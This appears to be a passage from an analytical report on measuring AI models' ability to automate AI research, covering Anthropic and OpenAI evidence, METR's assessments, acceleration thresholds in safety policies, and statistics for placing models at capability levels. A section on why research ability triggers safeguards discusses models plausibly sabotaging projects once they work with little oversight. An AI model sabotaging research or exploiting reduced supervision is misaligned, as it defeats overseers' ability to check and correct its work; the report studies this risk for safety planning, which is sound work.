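| Choose problems | Decide what the team should build next quarter | More than the researcher level requires |

The coder level has no clear counterpart here, because Anthropic's distinction doesn't include how much help a person gives with an unfamiliar task.

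Anthropic's best evidence on specified tasks is a test it repeats with every model it releases. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

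Because the task stays the same, researchers' choices can't explain the improvement. Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is and don't represent speed-ups in real training. Solutions from earlier runs could also contaminate the test if they enter the training data. A faster program doesn't show whether the model used known techniques or invented one.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted only clear successes that needed no corrections.

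The lack of corrections is weaker evidence on open-ended tasks than on simple ones, because an engineer who doesn't know the answer may not notice a mistake. But some tasks allow a clear check. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with two to three days for a person.

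Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% for October, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI sorted them by how long they would take. Each company also used its own judge on its own staff's requests.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers:

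share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. The agents used about $18,000 of computing and worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times the 80 or so hours that two people would work in a full-time week.

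This is Anthropic's best evidence for the researcher level. People chose the problem and the scoring method, which the level allows, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, so it is less important than it looks from the 97%, but it may still hold for smaller models. For it to qualify, specialists would have to find the agents' method new and worth knowing.

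Anthropic has no comparable figure for choosing problems, where it says large gaps remain. Its closest test measures how well models choose the next step in an investigation. The researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

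These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If people chose badly at one moment in five, a model that scored 64% at those moments and 20% at the rest would do better than them about 29% of the time overall. Such a model could still be useful as a second opinion when an investigation is stuck. But choosing the next step in an investigation is a much narrower task than deciding which investigation to start.

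### Usage, spending and code

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Kahn describes the August figure as more than three days of research output, but eight hours spent on a failed approach also count as a full agent-workday. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

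Spending is just as hard to interpret. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI notes that the increase can reflect more activity, but also a move to more expensive models or changes in how models and harnesses behave.

How much researchers would give up for agents is better evidence of the agents' value. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, each remaining person would have to produce about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6) to make up the loss. This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical question, but it is well below some other estimates of how much AI helps.

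In a March poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, partly because a true fourfold gain should already have come close to doubling the pace of AI progress. This relies on the post's guess that making labour about five times faster would be enough to double the pace, whereas Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the observed gain.

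The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. One reason is Amdahl's law, which describes how the slower parts of a process limit its overall speed. If a share a of the work becomes s times faster, then:

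overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the engineer works only 1.8 times faster overall. Anthropic has found that code review has become a bottleneck. The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much guidance Claude needed, since it includes both code written from a detailed plan and code written from only a goal.

Experiments are closer to research than lines of code are, and at OpenAI their number hasn't kept up with the use of agents. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI also had much more computing power by then. In November, a reader of OpenAI's charts noted that researchers' use of agents had grown about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). Limited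 computing power, larger experiments or more use of agents for other work could explain this. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether people are choosing better ones.

Some of the extra activity is work that people would not otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude it would probably not have been done, so Anthropic gained more reliable software but did not save four years of salary.

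Engineers seem to commonly use agents for work outside their usual tasks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a paper on what engineers' spending on agents measures, includes a 2026 survey that asked engineers for the agents' main value. Of 74 substantive answers, 31% named speed on usual tasks and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies. Others described exploring ideas they would not have tried before. A calculation of hours saved on existing work would miss the value of the last two uses.

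Such calculations can also miss some of the time that agents take up. About 18% of survey respondents described time spent checking agents' output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The survey's question about hours saved or lost covered only respondents' own use of agents, so it left out time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

Staff can also estimate the difficulty of each task directly. For *Atria Dawn*, 56 participants in an AI development project contributed 769 task records and estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI. They were told to assume the same scope and quality, and could answer that the task would have been infeasible. They knew the work better than a classifier would, but they had to imagine doing it without AI. The project also tracked agents' actions per human prompt. This measure has the same weakness as counting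 interventions, because a long plan counts as one prompt.

### Who had the ideas

Usage figures can't show who made the main decisions in a project, so OpenAI's interviews with researchers are more relevant to the researcher level. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

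The phrase "helped generate" could describe work at either the researcher or the coder level. If Codex proposed a new training method that worked, that could be a contribution at the researcher level, but it would be closer to the coder level if a researcher suggested the method and Codex worked out the details.

Outsiders can rarely check such accounts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had access to internal data for its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it still had to leave out most of its best evidence. Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

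Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If these evaluators could read a random sample of sessions, including the opening requests, they could report how much guidance people gave and whether the tasks were new, without revealing the research.

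## Research ability as a trigger for safety measures

AI companies use evidence about research ability partly to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. Several have published a threshold and the measures they plan to take when a model reaches it. This lets a company settle the rule before it has a particular model it wants to use or sell.

### Why AI research has its own threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 lists automated research as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside sabotage by AI models and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thinks that highly capable models could bring very rapid progress in technical fields. Such progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people control the models, and models with dangerous goals of their own could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic focuses particularly on AI research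 because rapid progress there could create many further risks.

Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a company needs six months to strengthen its security, and a dangerous ability is a year away at the usual pace. If progress doubles in speed, the company has to start at once. If it triples, the ability arrives two months before the company is ready. Outsiders have even less warning, because a model can be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

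A model that can do a researcher's work is also likely to get less supervision. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely while people review and rework what models produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible once models carry out large technical projects with very little oversight, as senior employees do, and it expects models as capable as its own research scientists to work that way routinely. Much would still depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

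### An assistant, an entry-level researcher or a speed-up

The companies describe their thresholds in terms of what a model can do, how much it speeds up progress, or both.

| Policy | What reaches the threshold | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, or a dramatic acceleration of AI development | Either |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
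| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As much impact as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Effect |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms; separately, progress substantially faster than in the past | One threshold for each |

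None of these thresholds matches the assistant, coder or researcher level. To automate an entry-level researcher's work, a model has to do the whole job, but like a new employee, it doesn't need to have discovered anything. OpenAI's "assistant" is far above the assistant level, because it is comparable to a mid-career engineer, who can handle unfamiliar work with little guidance. OpenAI's threshold is also based on the impact on its researchers, so a large number of weaker agents might reach it together.

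Anthropic has changed its wording several times. In March 2025 it split the two conditions of its 2024 policy into separate thresholds. By spring 2026 its description of the danger no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the concern as AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. That is a much higher standard, because a company could automate all its junior research jobs and still be unable to replace such a team.

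Anthropic defined "dramatically" as a doubling so that it could be checked. In April it judged that Mythos Preview's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version that took effect in July. Under that version, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, and the cause must plausibly be AI that automates research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

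Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. For each threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lists the measures the company plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the industry recommendations, because one developer can't make the whole industry safe.

### The staff survey of February 2026

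In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, did long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was far from automating all the activities research requires. Anthropic's safeguards against this risk were monitoring the model's research ability and checking it for dangerous goals.

Part of the evidence was an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. Much of this evidence was not public.

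METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all of them say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 14% of all its researchers could still think the answer is yes. With a larger sample of 200, all saying no, that figure would fall to 1.5%. One missing answer hardly changes these percentages, but it matters if the person who didn't reply was the one with doubts.

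A question that only offers the choice between a model that can replace a researcher and one that can't may miss a large speedup, because someone whose work now takes half as long will still choose "can't". METR found the same weakness in the report's main argument, which didn't account for the possibility that models could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR could not have confirmed it from the report alone.

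### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains from successive models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a post by LessWrong user wunan, and Brinsa reports those for October 2026.

| Model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 employees | Median about 4 times |
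| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls | Average about 12 times |

The respondents and the questions differed, so these figures can't be read as a trend. People also judge their own speed badly. Kwa (2026) cites a METR experiment from early 2025, in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explained part of that mistake, but it would explain much less of a similar mistake by Anthropic's staff.

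Even an accurate survey would measure something different from the threshold, which concerns the company's progress. Kwa converts one into the other with a formula based on an argument by Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The threshold counts only AI's contribution, so the calculation holds computing power at 1, and labour must become about 3.5 times faster to double the rate of progress. If staff really worked 12 times faster, progress would be about 3.9 times faster, which is far above what METR measured.

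Cotra uses a different calculation and finds that the Slack polls fit METR's result surprisingly well. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months of faster progress the necessary labour speed-up might be about tenfold.

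Both calculations depend on rough assumptions about how labour and computing power combine. A company could cite the same fourfold gain in a survey as evidence that it had passed the threshold, using Kwa's formula, or that it was still well short, using Cotra's. Surveys are more useful for detecting change, provided the company asks a similar group the same question each time.

### August: a speed-up just below two

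By August, Anthropic's task tests had become much less informative because its models had saturated them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the updated threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording for AI research harder to understand but acceptable. He worries more broadly that companies will change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model crosses it and seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need to be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when they are about to affect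 a company.

The report also covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model. A company that looked only at a general index of capabilities could have missed a substantial gain in Model 2's research ability. It was only 1.5 points ahead on that index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

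Kwa had already made an independent estimate in July from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, Kwa's formula gives a √8-fold, or about 2.8-fold, increase in their total output. Amdahl's law gives a 1.8-fold increase for coding that is eight times faster. Kwa's figure is higher because the formula assumes that extra code has some value, for instance because it lets researchers test more ideas.

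AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa corrected for this with a very uncertain figure from METR's 2025 experiment, allowed for AI's smaller effect on important code, and got a labour speed-up between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's preferred estimate was about 2.5, which corresponds to progress about 1.7 times as fast. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions, but the result was compatible with Anthropic's public position.

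The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

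No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. With a standard error of 0.3, which would be small for this kind of measurement, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

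### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wrote that review as part of a much larger assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

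The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

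The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The size of a point on the index is also a matter of choice. Solving several more of the hardest benchmarks is a small step if they are close together in difficulty, but a large one if they are far apart. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

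When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but much less certain how much AI contributed. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

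Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with this evidence, they might not be able to tell whether the guess is right, since METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

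The arrangement also put some pressure on METR's independence. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable but depends on two details of the wording.

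One difference is the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above METR's baseline, the same data would give a speed-up of 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

The other is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. A speed-up of 1.9 means progress is 90% faster than before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 72 percentage points, AI alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7. Anthropic would be below the threshold if AI had to account for a full doubling. It could be above the threshold if the threshold only required progress to double, with AI as the main cause, which is closer to Cotra's paraphrase.

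These details matter less if the threshold is an early warning. A company that waits until the whole range of estimates is above a twofold speedup may not act until progress is three or four times as fast. By then it will have lost much of the time the warning could have given it. The word "expect" in the July version allows Anthropic to act sooner, and METR's estimate is a good reason to do so.

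### How agents can double progress without new ideas

METR's report also shows that an acceleration threshold measures something different from the researcher level. Progress had roughly doubled while people still supplied the most important ideas in the most important parts of model training. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to those parts, although researchers described "signs of life". The models may well have made smaller contributions of their own.

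Coder-level agents can produce such a speed-up by carrying out people's ideas. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because the programming would take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas a month and each takes two days to try, so the researcher can try ten in 20 working days. If agents can implement all 20 from the researcher's plans, and one idea in ten works, the number of useful results doubles from one a month to two, even though the researcher came up with every idea.

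The real gain would be smaller. A good researcher would have tried the ten most promising ideas first, so the other ten would succeed less often. Twenty experiments also need twice as much computing power as ten. But a company with hundreds of researchers and thousands of agents could still double its progress, even if no agent had a new idea worth knowing.

Conversely, an agent could reach the researcher level in AI research without speeding up progress much. If it made one useful discovery a year while the company's staff made a hundred of similar value, progress would be only 1% faster. A small developer might have an excellent agent but too few chips to run many copies or test their ideas. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was a major contribution to mathematics, but it did not directly speed up the development of AI.

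### Thresholds based on effect or on ability

A threshold based on effect measures the danger more directly. If the pace of progress doubles, governments and safety researchers have less time to respond, whether the cause is one brilliant model or a million competent ones. Such a threshold also counts kinds of help that no test covers, and it doesn't saturate when models solve every task. Similarly, people can use Greenblatt's acceleration scale without agreeing on how intelligent a system is.

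The main disadvantage is that a company has to use a model for months before the company's progress shows a new trend, and the model could do harm in that time. The measurement is also very imprecise, and outsiders need the company's private data to make it.

Another gap in Anthropic's threshold is that it excludes faster growth in computing power. Under Kwa's formula, if computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made labour 3.5 times faster, progress would be about five times as fast. AI's own contribution would only just have reached a factor of two, but people would have to cope with the whole fivefold acceleration.

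A test of ability can give a warning before employees start using a model widely. It can also cover risks that don't depend on how much the model speeds up research. A model that can run a research project without supervision might be able to sabotage one, even if the company runs too few copies to speed up its research. The same test can apply to a developer with a small budget, and outside evaluators can repeat it.

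These tests are less independent in practice than that suggests. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days for its September assessment and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Ability tests also saturate, as Anthropic's did, and a threshold set at full automation can be too high to cover agents that already speed up everyone's work.

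The two kinds of threshold fail in different circumstances, so a policy is safer if either one can trigger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold works this way, but both of its conditions are very demanding. A more useful version would make both easier to meet. The company would test each new model's ability to work without guidance before giving it to staff, then track the pace of progress to catch what the test missed. Easier conditions would cause more false alarms, so the first measures should do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as closer monitoring and a review by outsiders with access to the unredacted data.

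## From results to a level

A level is a claim about what a model can do, which evaluators infer from its success rates on tests. To do this, they must decide which tasks count, how often the model must succeed, how much guidance it may receive, and whether strong performance in one phase of research can make up for weak performance in another. Two evaluators who decide these differently can place the same model at different levels even if they agree about every result.

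### The four decisions

A model's success rate always depends partly on how people select the tasks. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated organisation. Coding agents generated 3,354 tasks, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. Such a benchmark is good for comparing models, but agents will probably do worse on it than on ordinary office work. A company's logs have the opposite bias, because people delegate tasks they expect to go well. To place a model at a level for a particular team, an evaluator could list the tasks the team expects in the next few months and draw a random sample before anyone tries the model on them.

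The tasks also have to be labelled correctly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers to 700 Erdős problems don't give a success rate, because some were old solutions from the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

The required success rate should depend on how easily people notice a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time can still save work if its failed programs crash, but even 90% may be too low if a wrong analysis looks just like a right one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting time horizons at several success rates, such as 50% and 80%, which lets readers apply their own standard.

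The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine scales of ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably, but the OECD doesn't set a required percentage. The levels are in order of difficulty, so AI at one level should also manage everything below it. But a model that reaches the coder level hasn't necessarily reached the assistant level, so a placement rule has to cover both.

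The rule for guidance needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because an agent given a plan that contains the finished program only has to copy it. For the coder level, an evaluator might allow one page of steps and three corrections, with no code or completed arguments in either. For the assistant level, the agent would get only the request a colleague would normally send.

Medical schools have long had to decide whether strong results in some parts of an assessment can make up for weak results in others. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons performed simulated operations at eight stations. Nine passed on their overall mark, but only one passed every station.

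Requiring a pass in every part is stricter but less dependable, because each part adds another chance of a wrong verdict. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) reports on 147 medical students who had to pass three separate exams. Each exam was fairly reliable, but the combined verdict matched the students' estimated true standing only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Similarly, an agent with a 90% chance of passing a test of each of the six research phases has only a 53% chance of passing all six, if the results are independent.

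Placement at the researcher level should still depend on the agent's weakest phase, other than choosing the question, because nobody else is there to do what the agent can't. At the assistant and coder levels, a person can take over a weak phase, so the agent's performance in a typical phase is a better guide to its usefulness.

### One model under two rules

An evaluator tests an invented model on a random sample of an AI team's tasks and gets these results.

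| Tasks | Help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 90% |
| Unfamiliar | None | 20% |
| The same unfamiliar tasks | Steps supplied | 75% |

Under one rule, a model passes a type of task if it succeeds on at least half of the tasks of that type. The model passes on conventional tasks and on unfamiliar tasks when given the steps, but fails on unfamiliar tasks without them, so this rule places it at the coder level. Its guidance gap is 55 points.

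Under another rule, which requires 80%, the same results place the model at the assistant level. It still passes on conventional tasks, but its score of 75% on unfamiliar tasks where the steps are given is too low.

Both placements are useful, depending on whether someone will check the output. The model turns a researcher's plan into a working program three times in four, which is useful to know if the researcher can quickly tell whether a program works. A team that wants to use the output unchecked should know that the model is dependable only on conventional work, where it still fails one time in ten.

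### How the placement changes with the field

The averages could hide large differences between fields. Suppose the sample contained equal numbers of tasks from three fields.

| Field | Conventional, unaided | Unfamiliar, unaided | Unfamiliar, with steps | Level under the 50% rule | Level under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 98% | 5% | 92% | Coder | Coder |
| Mathematical proofs | 94% | 52% | 88% | Researcher, if the results qualify | Coder |
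| Model architecture | 78% | 3% | 45% | Assistant | Below assistant |
| All three | 90% | 20% | 75% | Coder | Assistant |

Under the 80% rule, the average puts the model at the assistant level, which is wrong for every field. Two fields are at the coder level and the third is below the assistant level. These differences are invented but plausible, since OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models.

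The entry for mathematical proofs needs more than a success rate, because the unaided proofs would also have to meet the researcher level's other conditions.

### How many tasks are enough

A success rate from a small test is only a rough estimate of the model's true rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 14 of 20 tasks, or 70%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

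Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this becomes (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The interval includes 50%, so 14 successes in 20 tasks don't show that the model succeeds more often than it fails. With 70 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would be 60% to 78%, which is entirely above 50%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small tests. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out, its interval shrinks to a single point, 0%, when a model never succeeds, as if the test had proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval for no successes in 20 tasks is 0% to 16%.

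Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of models with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came much closer to its stated confidence on small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass-or-fail results.

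For the invented model, the number of tasks decides which placements the evidence supports.

| Observed rate | Interval with 20 tasks | Interval with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, conventional | 70% to 97% | 83% to 94% |
| 20%, unfamiliar and unaided | 8% to 42% | 13% to 29% |
| 75%, unfamiliar with steps | 53% to 89% | 66% to 82% |

Twenty tasks of each kind are enough to place the model at the coder level under the 50% rule. Under the 80% rule, they can't show that it reaches even the assistant level, because its true rate on conventional work could be 70%. A hundred tasks are enough to show that it does, but they leave a small possibility that it belongs at the coder level. Placing the model separately in each field takes many more tasks. If the 52% for proofs came from 50 problems, the interval would run from 39% to 65%.

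These calculations assume that the results are independent. Running 20 tasks five times each gives less information than running 100 different tasks once each, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on games, intervals that allow for grouping of this kind were typically about four times as wide as plain Wilson intervals.

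Different tasks can be related too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures selected from Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom think it would be surprising, but possible, for a single insight to solve all seven, in which case the seven successes would be evidence of only one good idea.

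### Doing something once and doing it reliably

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Many papers report neither. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores too often come from a single run and that papers rarely give the number of runs.

Even the best agents solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In the simulated organisation, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs, it solved 84% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, these figures would have been about 97% and 32%. It therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or not at all on others. A team could find out which of its own tasks fall into each group by running them several times.

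More attempts widen the gap between the share of tasks a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% at least once but only 18% every time. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable, solving 48% every time. A ranking by best attempts would put Kimi K3 first, but a company that wanted dependable work would do better with Opus 5.

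Reliability is harder to define at the researcher level, because a model can't discover the same thing twice. A second proof of the same theorem may show that the first wasn't a fluke, but it usually isn't a new contribution. Reliability at this level therefore has to mean the share of different problems on which the model makes a contribution.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark measures both kinds of reliability. Each of its 68 conjectures was important enough that a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance, and solved two. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 1% to 10%. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts, often with larger budgets.

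| Solved conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

The model solved conjecture 74 repeatedly but failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures. These results are strong evidence that it can reach the researcher level in mathematics without help, but they give a mathematician little reason to expect it to solve a particular famous problem.

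A single discovery shows only that a model can do something once, because people may have tried many other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem has a 63% chance of solving at least one in 100. With 4,000 problems, roughly the number OpenAI attempted for its October release, it would solve about 40. Someone who saw only the solutions couldn't tell whether the model succeeded 1% of the time or 50%.

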